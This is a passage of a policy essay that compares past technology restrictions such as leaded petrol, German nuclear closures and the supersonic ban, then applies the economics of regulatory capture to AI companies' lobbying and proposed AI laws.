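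Peltzman's article also set aside safety, which matters for a claim libertarians still make. Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* quotes Charles Hooper and David Henderson, who say the 1962 law was a worse tragedy than thalidomide because it caused deaths for six decades and would have done "little or nothing" to prevent the original disaster. They're right that the FDA had already refused to let companies sell thalidomide. But American doctors had been giving it to patients as an experimental drug, under very light supervision. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving AI models much as the FDA approves drugs, mentions 17 abnormal births in the United States. The law's new controls on trials addressed that problem, but its requirement to prove effectiveness didn't, so a critic could sensibly want to keep the controls and drop the requirement.

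### Nuclear power

Critics often say that safety rules priced nuclear power out of the American market. In *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (2020), Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues examined the costs of 107 American plants. Each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled, the cost of building a plant more than doubled, whereas industry forecasts assume that costs fall with experience. Costs rose even among plants of the same standard design.

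For one common type of nuclear plant, indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings made up 72% of the increase in construction costs between 1976 and 1987. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants faster technological progress, cites that figure to argue that regulation was the main cause. That may be right, but bad management also raises supervision costs.

Eash-Gates and colleagues broke down the increase in the cost of the containment building, the steel and concrete structure around the reactor, from 1976 to 2017. They attributed about 30% of the increase directly to safety compliance, such as inspections that interrupted site work. Roughly another 30% came from research and design changes, which had several purposes, including safety. The rest came from declining on-site performance that no regulation had directly required. In one set of interviews,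 workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, largely because tools and materials were missing or crews got in each other's way.

The 30% probably understates the effect of regulation as a whole, because rules can also prompt a redesign or demoralise a crew. It also depends on how the researchers judged the cause of each change, and it covers one building that accounted for a few percent of a plant's cost. Because the study measures construction costs, it leaves out the accidents that the rules prevented. The Cato Institute's *Would Carbon Tax Rejuvenate Nuclear Energy* concedes that some of the rules followed real events, such as a 1975 fire at an Alabama plant, and that nobody knows whether the rules as a whole were worth their cost.

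The evidence is better for Germany, which shut about half its nuclear capacity after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and scheduled the rest for closure. *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) estimated what would have happened if the reactors had stayed open. The researchers trained a machine-learning model on data from German power plants for 2010 to 2019 to predict each plant's hourly output from demand, fuel prices, renewable supply and grid limits (Deschenes, 2022, *Out of phase*). They then ran the model with and without the closures.

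Coal plants and foreign suppliers replaced most of the lost nuclear power. In *The Unintended Consequences*, Winters compares 2017 with a scenario without the closures. Nuclear plants produced 86 terawatt-hours instead of 139, and hard coal alone replaced more than half of the difference. Air pollution from power stations killed about 8,550 people instead of 7,410, so the closures caused around 1,140 additional deaths that year.

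Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) quoted an early version of the study, which put the total cost at about $12 billion a year. The published version puts it at €3 billion to €8 billion, and critics of the phase-out should use that range.

The main challenge is that closing reactors also reduces the risk of an accident and the amount of waste to store, benefits that Deschenes admits are hard to quantify. Suppose a serious accident would cost Germany €500 billion. The closures would then have to prevent one every 60 to 170 years to justify their cost of €3 billion to €8 billion a year. Chernobyl and Fukushima are the two worst accidents in roughly 18,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide. At that rate, ten reactors would have an accident that serious about every 900 years. This estimate is crude, but it supports the conclusion of Jarvis and colleagues that officials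 would have to greatly overestimate the danger to think the closures worthwhile.

Germany's nuclear phase-out stayed popular anyway, with 81% support in a 2015 survey. Germans remembered Chernobyl, but nobody can trace a particular death from lung disease to a particular coal plant.

### Supersonic flight

A plane that flies faster than sound trails a shock wave, which people on the ground hear as a boom. In 1964 the American government tested public tolerance by flying supersonic jets over Oklahoma City about eight times a day for six months. Thousands of residents complained, and about a quarter of the residents interviewed said they could never learn to live with the noise. In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration banned civil supersonic flight over land.

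The US ban on supersonic flight over land limited speed, although the harm came from noise. A plane quiet enough to bother nobody would still have been illegal, so manufacturers had little reason to design one. Eli Dourado and Samuel Hammond argued in a 2016 paper for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, that the government should set a noise limit instead. In January 2025, a small test aircraft built by Boom Supersonic broke the sound barrier over California without an audible boom on the ground. That June, President Trump ordered the Federal Aviation Administration to repeal the ban and write a noise standard.

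It's unclear whether the ban deprived Americans of fifty years of faster travel, because no study of it has a counterfactual as careful as the German one. Congress had stopped paying for Boeing's supersonic airliner in 1971. Pan Am and TWA gave up their options to buy Concorde in January 1973, a few months before the ban took effect, though they may have anticipated it, since the agency had proposed it in 1970. Then oil prices quadrupled, which was terrible for a plane that burned so much fuel. Without the ban there might have been a thriving industry or just a few more Concordes. The safer criticism is that a noise limit would have protected the people below just as well and left engineers free to try to meet it.

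### Lead and ozone

Leaded petrol is an unusual case because researchers could measure the harm in people's blood. A national health survey in the United States collected blood samples from 1976 to 1980, while refineries were cutting the lead in petrol. A team led by Joseph Annest found that average blood lead fell by 37% over those four years, closely tracking the amount of lead refineries used. By about 1990 the average was more than three-quarters below its late-1970s level.

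This compares the same population with itself a few years earlier, so other changes in those years could have affected the result. For example, manufacturers were also removing lead from paint and food cans. But blood lead rose and fell with the seasonal changes in petrol lead, which is hard to explain by paint.

The cost of removing lead from petrol was modest. In 1985 the Environmental Protection Agency expected its final big cut to cost refiners about $600 million the following year and bring benefits of about $1.9 billion, or several times that if it counted a disputed effect on adults' blood pressure. The agency also let refineries that beat the limit sell credits to those that hadn't, so the cuts came first where they were cheapest. Most new cars already needed unleaded petrol, because lead ruined their catalytic converters. One replacement additive, MTBE, later leaked into groundwater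 and several states banned it, but the harm was much smaller than that of lead poisoning.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted the chemicals, mainly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), that were destroying the ozone layer. A team led by Paul Newman at NASA simulated a world without the treaty. In their model, CFC production grew by 3% a year, and two-thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065. The growth rate is a weak point, because American consumers had already begun to abandon CFC spray cans in the 1970s and some governments would surely have acted alone as the damage grew. But slower growth would only have postponed the loss, and the chemicals stay in the atmosphere for decades.

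A handful of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they could develop replacements. The chemicals show up in air samples, so inspectors didn't have to search every factory. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again. Researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions dropped within about two years.

Governments also tightened the treaty repeatedly as the science improved. In 2016 they agreed to reduce some of the replacements, because these turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases.

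### Genetic engineering and biological weapons

In 1974 a group of prominent biologists asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. They feared that an altered bacterium might spread a disease. About 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California the following February. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, issued guidelines that prohibited the most worrying experiments and specified suitable laboratories and weakened strains of bacteria for the others.

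The agency then paid for research into the danger. In one experiment, scientists gave mice bacteria that carried the DNA of a tumour virus, and found the bacteria far less infectious than the virus. The agency began relaxing the rules in late 1978, and within a few years most experiments no longer needed special permission.

The restrictions on genetic engineering made some research harder. In 1978 a Harvard team flew to a British germ-warfare laboratory to do insulin research that required the highest level of containment, and the experiment failed. But genetically engineered insulin was on sale in America by the end of 1982, so the delay can't have been enormous.

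The case is good evidence that scientists can slow down briefly without ruining a field, but poor evidence that slowing down prevented a disaster. No epidemic came from recombinant DNA research, but there might not have been one without the guidelines either, and their later relaxation suggests that the original fear was exaggerated. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 appeal, came to regret it.

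The Biological Weapons Convention has a worse record. It took effect in 1975, and more than a hundred countries eventually joined. The treaty outlawed developing or possessing biological weapons but provided no inspectors. The Soviet Union, one of the governments responsible for the treaty, secretly expanded its own programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. Much of the work was hidden behind a civilian pharmaceutical organisation.

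In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how big the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992. In 1994 a team led by the biologist Matthew Meselson published a map showing that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the facility.

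The governments that complied with the treaty gave up their weapons while the largest programme in the world kept growing. A defender of the treaty can plausibly argue that other countries might have built such weapons without it, since it made the weapons disreputable.

### Famous cases and forgotten ones

Nearly all the examples so far are well known, which makes them a biased sample. People write about a restriction when it goes spectacularly wrong or prevents something terrible. Hardly anybody studies a rule whose harms and benefits were both small. Critics can therefore find support in thalidomide and Germany, and supporters in lead and ozone.

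One remedy is to collect cases by some other criterion. Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, did this in her 2022 essay *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* to test the common claim that people can't hold back a technology that somebody would find valuable. Her list of technologies that societies have slowed or declined to pursue includes human cloning, geoengineering, gene drives (which spread a chosen gene through a wild population) and many kinds of medical research. If she's right about even some of these, the claim is false as a general rule.

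Her list is much less useful for deciding whether restraint is wise. She looked for examples of restraint, so we can't use the list to estimate how often attempts at restraint fail. Some of the technologies might have attracted little money anyway, and others proceeded in one country while another held back. The list also mixes good decisions with bad ones, since governments can stop valuable technologies that they should allow. By her account, the FDA prevented human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacteria kill about 500,000 people a year.

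### Five conditions, and how AI compares

The cases differ in at least five ways that could explain why some restrictions turned out better than others.

| Restriction | Was there a good substitute? | Could people measure the harm? | Were producers few and visible? | Was the replacement worse? | Did the rules change with the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
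| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Yes, within a few years | Yes | Yes | No, though some warmed the climate | Yes |
| Recombinant DNA | Yes, safer strains and laboratories | Only after experiments | Mostly | No | Yes, within three years |
| New drugs after 1962 | Often not | Partly | Yes | Sometimes | Slowly |
| German nuclear power | Not quickly enough | Not the accident risk | Yes | Yes, coal | No |
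| Supersonic flight | Only slower planes | Yes | Yes | No | Not for 52 years |
| Biological weapons | Not applicable | Rarely | No | Not applicable | No inspections added |

Seven cases can't establish five causes, and a different choice of cases might suggest other conditions. But the table does show that a restriction can do damage without backfiring. The drug law and the supersonic ban deprived people of something useful, but neither seems to have increased the harm it was aimed at. Germany's closures backfired only if the target was deaths from electricity generation in general. If the target was reactor accidents, the closures did reduce the risk, but they did far more harm than that reduction justified. So a critic who cites these cases against an AI law usually has evidence that restriction can do serious harm, and still needs a separate argument that this law would increase the danger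 it is meant to reduce.

Whether a restriction on AI leaves people with a good substitute depends on the restriction. Drivers who could no longer buy leaded petrol switched to unleaded. Similarly, a company that has to isolate its AI agents better during tests can still run the tests, much as researchers could keep working in the safer laboratories of the 1970s. A halt on more capable models is closer to the drug case. People could keep using existing models for most purposes, but those models would not be a substitute if finding a cure for a disease required a better one.

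Blood tests could measure the public's exposure to lead from petrol, but no equivalent test exists for its exposure to an AI catastrophe, although testers can learn a good deal about what a model can do. Even *Certified Safe*, which favours approval, lists the design of reliable safety experiments among the major obstacles. The closest precedent is recombinant DNA in 1975, when the danger was also hypothetical. Biologists then settled much of the question with cheap experiments in secure laboratories. AI researchers can try the same if they contain their tests better than OpenAI did before the Hugging Face break-in.

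The table suggests that having few, visible producers helps regulation less than its supporters might expect. Drug companies, airlines and German utilities were all easy to find, which is partly why mistaken rules did them so much damage. Rules are easier to enforce on visible producers, whether or not the rules are good. Training frontier models resembles the cases where restrictions succeeded, whereas private copies of open-weight models are more like the Soviet laboratories. An international limit on training would fall somewhere in between, because a satellite can find a huge data centre but can't show what its computers are doing.

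Nobody knows yet whether restricting AI would repeat Germany's mistake of replacing something with a more harmful alternative. It would if a rule drove dangerous users from closely monitored models to ones without safeguards. But a novelist who switches to a less restricted chatbot probably endangers no one, so the number of users who switched would be a poor measure of the harm. Jarvis and colleagues had years of hourly records from power plants, while regulators have no comparable data on where people go when an AI service becomes unavailable.

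The last condition, revision, may matter most for a technology that changes this quickly. The National Institutes of Health could relax its recombinant DNA guidelines without asking Congress, which considered a statute on the subject in 1977 but never passed one. American AI policy doesn't clearly resemble either group yet, because there's no comprehensive federal statute to revise. The quick end to the June 2026 restriction on Anthropic's models is little evidence of how easily Congress would correct a restriction.

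If Congress wrote a threshold into law and gave nobody the power to change it, the threshold would be harder to correct, and the closest precedent would be the supersonic ban. The disputed figure of 10^25 operations was close to the frontier in early 2023, and the leading models have since far exceeded it. The number of operations is also only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is, as speed was to how much noise a plane made.

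## How to tell whether a rule serves the firms it regulates

A threshold in a law determines which companies must comply, so companies have a reason to argue about where it is set. If Congress picks a bad threshold, it may have made an honest mistake, or it may have given somebody what they lobbied for, which critics call regulatory capture. Economists have a theory of why capture happens, but the theory is hard to prove in a particular case.

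### Why four firms can outbid 100 million buyers

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which then operates mainly for the industry's benefit. He treated regulation as a product that organised groups demand and governments supply in exchange for votes, campaign money and jobs. Economists had previously assumed that governments regulate to correct market failures.

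Suppose a rule raises the price of a product, costing each of 100 million buyers $2 a year and giving each of four firms $50 million, a transfer of $200 million in total. If well-informed voters decided on this rule alone, the buyers would easily defeat it. But voters choose representatives, who take positions on hundreds of questions. A buyer who wants to stop the rule has to hear about it, work out what it does and find out which candidates support it. Most people reasonably don't do that to save $2. A firm that expects lobbying to raise the rule's chances by 20 percentage points can spend almost $10 million on it and still expect to come out ahead.

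The buyers could pool their money, but if one in a hundred gave the full $2, the campaign would have only $2 million. Each buyer would also do better to let the others pay, because defeating the rule saves everyone $2 whether or not they contributed. Economists call this free riding. The firms face the same temptation, but when there are only four of them, they can easily see who hasn't paid.

In this example money only changes hands. Stigler thought that in practice the rest of the community loses more than the industry gains. But suppose the rule also prevents accidents that would have cost bystanders $500 million a year. The firms have the same reason to lobby for it and the buyers have the same reason not to fight it, yet the public is now $300 million better off. So the theory explains why the firms get the rule they want, but it doesn't show that the rule is bad.

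Stigler listed four favours that an industry may want from a government: cash, limits on new entrants, measures against substitutes (butter producers would like to suppress margarine), and price-fixing. He thought established firms usually prefer limits on entry to cash, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who then share it. Of the four favours, a law on frontier models would most plausibly limit entry. It could also hinder a substitute if it made open-weight models harder to publish.

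### Why the industry rarely gets everything

Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, showed why even a politician who cares only about staying in office won't give an industry all it wants. In his model, higher profits bring the politician support from the industry, and higher prices lose support among buyers. The politician sets the price at the point where

(support gained per extra dollar of profit) × (extra profit from a $1 price rise) = support lost from a $1 price rise

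Suppose that flying a passenger costs an airline $100. At a fare of $100, 80,000 people would fly, and each extra dollar reduces that number by 1,000. A monopolist would charge $140. Raising the fare from $100 to $101 gives the airline $79,000 and costs passengers about $79,500. Raising it from $139 to $140 costs passengers about $40,500 but gives the airline only $1,000, because it loses almost as much from empty seats as it gains from the higher fare. A politician who places any value on both passengers' votes and the airline's support will therefore choose a fare between $100 and $140.

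Amodei's proposals don't set prices, but politicians can strike the same kind of bargain over exemptions, deadlines and penalties. Politicians can also favour small firms. Stigler found that under the oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of the oil they processed and the largest only 3.8%. An exemption for small AI developers might therefore be a sensible way to protect competition or a favour to those developers. The organised group doesn't have to be an industry, either. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) mentions property owners who use regulations to block new housing.

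In 1976 the economist Bruce Yandle joined a federal council that reviewed proposed regulations, expecting to teach the regulators some economics. To his surprise, people from the regulated industries sometimes worried that he would get rid of costly rules. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he explained this by analogy with laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws because they think drinking is wrong, and bootleggers support them because they sell illegal liquor while the legal shops are shut. The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to vote for the law.

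Critics of Amodei's plan cast safety advocates as the Baptists and the big AI companies as the bootleggers. Even if they're right, that doesn't settle whether the plan is good. Alcohol does real damage even if bootleggers profit from a Sunday closing law, but the law won't reduce drinking if everyone buys from them instead, however sincere the Baptists are. Sunday closing with serious raids on illegal sellers would satisfy the Baptists and give the bootleggers nothing. If Congress offered to pay for AI safety testing, it would be informative to see which companies still supported the rule.

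### The Civil Aeronautics Board

The most famous case of alleged capture is the regulation of American airlines. A 1938 law put them under a federal regulator, soon known as the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided who could fly between states, on which routes and at what fares. The airlines' trade association had supported the law. A company wanting to start a service had to show that the public needed it, and the existing airlines could object.

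In 1971 Stigler wrote that the board hadn't allowed a single new trunk line (a large airline flying the main routes) since 1938, though it did admit smaller airlines to local routes. Air travel had grown enormously in the meantime, so a lack of passengers can't explain the absence of new trunk lines. The domestic airlines also received $1.5 billion in "air mail" subsidies through 1968, even if they carried no mail. According to Stigler, they had quickly moved away from competitive bidding for mail contracts, which would have let rivals share the money.

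The Civil Aeronautics Board did not regulate airlines that flew only within California or Texas, and those airlines charged much less than the ones it did regulate for trips of similar length. California's busy routes and good weather made flying cheaper there, so the comparison exaggerates what regulation cost, but few economists thought weather could explain the whole gap.

But the regulated airlines weren't especially profitable. Since they couldn't compete on fares, they competed by offering more frequent flights and better meals, which used up much of the extra revenue. The board also held down fares on many short routes and let airlines make up the money on long ones. So some passengers shared the benefits of regulation, much as Peltzman's model predicts.

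Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, and the board closed at the end of 1984. New airlines entered, and inflation-adjusted fares fell over the following years. But fares had also been falling before 1978, as jets replaced propeller planes, so deregulation can't explain the whole decline. To measure what the board had cost travellers, an economist has to estimate what fares would have been if it had survived. Most who have tried this conclude that passengers as a whole gained, although fares rose on some short routes with few passengers.

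Carrigan and Coglianese's *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* points out that deregulation is awkward for Stigler's theory. If an industry controlled its regulator, it's hard to see why the industry would lose it. Yandle attributes airline deregulation to rising fuel prices, new aircraft, population shifts and well-publicised research, and partly to individuals such as Alfred Kahn, the economist who ran the board in its last years of full power. Yandle reported in 1983 that some airline executives wanted the old uniform fares back.

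The airline case is a better guide to developer licences than to safety tests. A licensing agency could eventually refuse applicants because the market already had enough companies, as the airline board did. Officials could not use that reason to fail a model on a test of whether it helps people make pathogens.

### What counts as evidence of capture

People often use the word "capture" for any rule that an industry likes. Wallach, in *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, calls it "a rather undisciplined political idea". His essay reviews a book that tries to supply the discipline, *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), edited by Carpenter and Moss. They ask anyone who alleges capture to show three things:

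1. What the public interest is in this case, in terms definite enough that evidence could prove the claim wrong. "The public wants good regulation" is too vague. "The public wants safe flights at the lowest fares that cover their cost" is specific enough.
2. That the policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's.
3. That the industry acted in order to bring this about, and that its actions plausibly caused an appreciable part of the change.

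Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board comes closer to meeting this standard than any other American case. Even there, they say, it is still hard to prove that the industry's actions caused the policy. The board might have refused the same applicants because its members sincerely believed that too much competition would ruin the airlines.

The last requirement matters because every rule benefits somebody, so if a gain were enough to prove capture, any rule could be called captured. In 1927, for example, the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the band of frequencies for broadcasting, and historians later attributed the refusal to established broadcasters who wanted to keep competitors out. David Moss and Jonathan Decker checked the records and found essentially no evidence for that explanation, according to the book's *Conclusion*, by Moss and Carpenter. Listeners and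 radio manufacturers had also supported the decision, because it kept costs down and made existing broadcasts easier to hear.

Stigler's own evidence on trucks suggests capture but doesn't establish it. He found that in the early 1930s, American states tended to set tighter weight limits on trucks where the average railway haul was short, which is where trucks competed most with trains. That fits capture by the railways, but Carrigan and Coglianese report another explanation, that thinly populated states have longer railway hauls and also less reason to worry about heavy trucks on their roads.

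Texas and Louisiana limited a truck to 7,000 pounds of cargo if it served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railway, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one. A heavy truck does the same damage to a road in both cases, which makes the difference harder to explain as a way to protect roads. When a rule draws a distinction that doesn't serve its stated purpose but does protect somebody's profits, lobbying becomes a much more likely explanation.

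Carpenter and Moss admit that this standard will leave some real capture unproved, because companies seldom write down a plan to harm the public. It's a sensible standard for rejecting a whole law on grounds of capture, but legislators shouldn't wait for that much proof before they fix a suspicious clause, since deleting an odd exemption does little harm if the suspicion is wrong.

### How much capture, and in which direction

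Lobbying can damage a rule without making it worthless. Carpenter and Moss call capture weak if the public is still better off with the rule than without it, and strong if the public would be better off with no rule or a completely different one.

Suppose a testing law would prevent $10 billion of expected harm and cost $4 billion, for a net benefit of $6 billion. If lobbyists add provisions that cost the public $2 billion, the law is still worth $4 billion. This is weak capture, and the right response is to remove the provisions. If the provisions cost $7 billion instead, the law would do $1 billion more harm than good. This is strong capture, and repealing the law would be better than leaving it alone. Moss and Carpenter suspect that most regulation suffers from some weak capture and that strong capture is quite rare. Their view is more an informed guess than a measurement, because they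 base it on a handful of case studies, mostly of American agencies.

Capture can also weaken a rule. Carpenter and Moss call this corrosive capture. A company might persuade an agency to inspect less often or interpret a law narrowly, or persuade Congress to replace strict state laws with a lenient federal one. In the 1990s and early 2000s, for instance, two federal banking agencies used preemption to exempt the banks they supervised from state mortgage laws. Carpenter and Moss think industries now try to weaken regulation much more often than they try to expand it. Sacks's accusation against Anthropic is about a barrier to entry, while Hashim's is about corrosive capture.

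If capture has weakened a safety rule, abolishing the rule would give the industry even more of what it wanted. A critic who wants to abolish an agency because it is captured therefore needs to say which kind of capture has occurred.

Regulators can also come to see the world as the industry does without anyone bribing or threatening them. James Kwak, who contributed a chapter to the book, calls this cultural capture. It's a plausible danger in AI, where a regulator would have to hire from a small pool of experts, many of whom have worked for AI companies or hope to. But officials may also agree with a company because it is right.

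### Support, opposition and accusations

A company may support a rule because the rule will hurt its competitors, but it may also have other reasons. It may already take a precaution and want its rivals to bear the same expense. It may worry that a careless rival will cause an accident and turn the public against the whole industry. It may expect some regulation anyway and prefer one federal law to fifty state laws. Or its managers may believe their own arguments for the rule. Several of these reasons could apply at once, and all except the wish to hurt competitors are compatible with a rule that serves the public.

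In 1992 the economist Kip Viscusi noted that large textile firms no longer asked for changes to a federal limit on cotton dust, which damages workers' lungs. He presumed that they had already paid for the equipment they needed to comply and now liked the limit because it made it harder for newcomers to compete. Carpenter and Moss object that rules also survive through inertia or public support. The firms' silence therefore wasn't enough to show their motives, though Viscusi may have been right about them.

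Industry opposition doesn't prove that a rule won't serve the industry, either. In 1892 Charles Perkins, a railway president, was considering seeking repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised him against it. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the popular demand for supervision while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and he expected it to become more sympathetic to the railways as it aged. His letter shows how an industry can dislike a regulator at first and later find it useful. It doesn't show that the commission did what he predicted, though historians have often quoted it as if it did. A company may also oppose a bill in public while negotiating exemptions that would make it acceptable.

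Still, an industry's opposition to a rule is some evidence that it didn't want the rule in the first place. ProMarket (2021) says industries have opposed new regulations too often to ignore. In its view, the lasting part of Stigler's theory is that once a government starts to regulate, the industry will always get a hearing, and anyone else who wants one has to organise.

An accusation of capture can also serve a commercial interest. A company that would have to pay for safety tests, or an investor in such companies, gains if voters come to see the tests as a racket. They may be joined by libertarians who sincerely distrust the state and would oppose the tests even with no money at stake. The accusation may still be true, and a motive isn't enough to discredit the people who attack a rule if it isn't enough to condemn the companies that support it.

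### What a fixed cost does to small firms

The strength of Sacks's complaint about fixed costs depends on the size of the firm. Suppose that complying with a rule costs every firm $5 million a year. (This is not an estimate for any actual bill.) An exemption might spare firms with revenues under $100 million.

| Yearly revenue | Cost as a share of revenue, no exemption | Cost as a share of revenue, with the exemption |
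|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 25% | 0% |
| $500 million | 1% | 1% |
| $50 billion | 0.01% | 0.01% |

If the smallest firm normally keeps 10% of its revenue as profit, it earns $2 million a year. Without the exemption, it would lose $3 million a year and probably close. The largest firm pays the same $5 million, so it gains on balance only if the rule keeps out competitors who would have reduced its profit by more than $5 million, a small amount for a company with $50 billion in revenue.

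The exemption spares the smallest firm, but the $500 million firm still pays a hundred times the share the giant does, and it is much closer than the smallest firm to becoming a serious competitor. The exemption also makes growth costly near the line. A firm with $99 million in revenue and a 10% margin makes $9.9 million. If it grows to $101 million, it has to comply and its profit falls to $5.1 million, which won't recover until revenue reaches about $149 million. Legislators could reduce the problem by phasing in the duties or setting a higher line. The revenue line in Anthropic's June framework would narrowly spare the $500 million firm, as long as the firm also stayed below the limit on research spending.

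A $5 million cost is also a more serious barrier when a newcomer's other costs are low. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, found that the market for the most capable models already tends towards monopoly, because they cost a great deal to train and very little to supply to one more customer. If training a competitive model costs $1 billion, the rule adds only half a percent, and a company that can raise $1 billion can raise another $5 million. The same rule could put a start-up that adapts somebody else's open-weight model out of business. Vipra and Korinek also warn that concentration may lead to more capture, which fits Stigler's theory, because a few rich companies can organise easily. But they add that a company with less competition may be under less pressure to release products quickly and neglect safety.

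A heavier burden on small firms doesn't prove capture. In 1987 Ann Bartel and Lacy Glenn Thomas reported that workplace-safety and environmental rules fell more heavily on small firms, and they called this predation. Carpenter and Moss reply that a statistical pattern can't show what anyone intended. The unequal burden can still be a good reason to change a rule, but that depends mainly on whether small firms can cause the same harm as large ones. If a company with $20 million in revenue can release a model that helps people make pathogens, exempting it would protect competition but leave the danger in place.

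### Signs to look for

These signs are worth checking in any proposal, but each can mislead.

- The rule exempts existing firms or products. Carrigan and Coglianese note that such an exemption raises newcomers' relative costs. A judge may wrongly assume favouritism where changing an old product would be impossible or absurdly expensive. Software is usually easier to change than a power station, so the excuse is weaker for an AI model that a company still controls.
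- The rule makes distinctions that its purpose can't explain, like the Texas truck limits. The usual mistake is to decide this too quickly. A revenue threshold looks irrelevant to danger, but it may be there to spare small firms.
- A company's wording appears in the final text. Companies know the technology, and legislators borrow competent drafting from anyone, including safety groups. It's more revealing to compare successive drafts and see which protections disappeared after whose meeting.
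- Officials move between the agency and the industry. Carpenter and Moss mention a telecommunications commissioner who cast pivotal votes for industry-friendly decisions and joined a regulated company just over a year later. That looks bad, but a judge needs to know whether the decisions were wrong. Barring everyone with industry experience could leave an agency that understands less and depends more on what companies tell it.
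- Nobody new enters the market. A judge can mistake high training costs for the effect of a rule. Refused applications are better evidence, and so is a similar market without the rule, as with the airlines in California. But a low number of refusals can mislead as well, because people don't apply if they expect to fail.
- The agency rarely punishes anyone. It may be captured, or short of money, or the firms may be obeying the law. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, many people called the agency that oversaw offshore drilling captured. Christopher Carrigan's study of it, which Moss and Carpenter summarise, found that voters and legislators had also pushed it towards the industry, and had given it aims that were hard to reconcile.
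- Incumbents fight repeal. They may be protecting a barrier to entry, or they may have spent money on a useful precaution and not want to face rivals who skip it. To tell these apart, a judge has to go back to whether the precaution works.

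## What AI companies have asked governments for

In May 2023 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, asked the US Senate for an agency that would license the most capable AI models. Three weeks later the investor Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's story of bootleggers and Baptists to AI in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He wrote that the bootleggers were chief executives who would profit from a cartel of "government-blessed AI vendors" protected from start-ups and open-source competitors.

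People have made the same accusation ever since, so there are now several years of letters, bills and donations to check it against.

### Who makes the accusation

Andreessen had a stake in the outcome. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI start-ups, and he sat on the board of Meta, which was publishing open-weight models at the time.

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, disagreed, writing that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". Amodei replied that the California law Anthropic had supported exempted firms with revenue under $500 million. He also said that Anthropic sells to start-ups and would gain nothing by hurting them. The second point is weak,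 because a company can value start-ups as customers and still not want them as competitors.

Sacks is a venture capitalist. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that he had kept stakes in hundreds of companies with AI products. He denied any conflict of interest, and the White House had given him ethics waivers.

After Amodei called for "pacing" in September 2026, Sacks told the companies to stop pretending they needed antitrust law suspended, according to Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026). The article names Meta as the competitor with the most to lose. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that China's state-run Global Times complained of "regulatory monopolies". Chinese developers would lose if Washington restricted open-weight models.

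Other critics have no AI product to protect. The media scholar Dave Karpf agrees with Amodei about the danger of a commercial race, but in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) he objects to letting the industry police itself. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, also wants regulation but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Both expect the companies to end up with too little supervision, which is nearly the reverse of Andreessen's complaint.

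### The companies' positions since 2022

The table lists the main positions, mostly from the companies' own letters, submissions and announcements.

| Date | Issue | What companies did | Stricter or lighter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | EU AI Act | OpenAI told EU officials that a general-purpose model such as GPT-3 wasn't high-risk in itself | Lighter |
| May 2023 | US licensing | OpenAI asked for a licensing agency | Stricter |
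| Late 2023 | EU AI Act | The French developer Mistral lobbied against binding rules for general-purpose models | Lighter |
| July–August 2024 | California's SB 1047 | OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed it; Anthropic asked for amendments, then gave it guarded support | Mostly lighter |
| March 2025 | Preemption | OpenAI asked the White House to relieve developers of state AI laws | Lighter |
| June 2025 | Preemption | Amodei opposed a ten-year freeze on state AI laws | Stricter |
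| July 2025 | EU code of practice | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to sign; Meta refused | Mixed |
| August–September 2025 | California's SB 53 | Anthropic endorsed it; OpenAI asked the state to accept compliance with federal or EU arrangements instead | Mixed |
| August 2025–February 2026 | Election spending | Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president funded one side, Anthropic the other | Mixed |
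| June 2026 | Federal law | Anthropic asked for mandatory testing and limited preemption | Stricter |
| September 2026 | Federal and state law | OpenAI asked for mandatory national rules and endorsed four California bills | Stricter |
| October 2026 | Federal law | Anthropic circulated a draft that would override much state law | Mixed |
| November 2026 | Federal law | Amodei asked for binding federal rules that states could exceed | Stricter |

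A company can both support a bill and weaken it, as Anthropic did with California's SB 1047. In a July 2024 letter, Anthropic asked legislators to drop a proposed agency and to stop the state from penalising developers before any harm had occurred. The legislators dropped the agency and narrowed the penalties. In August, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though he wasn't certain. Newsom vetoed the bill.

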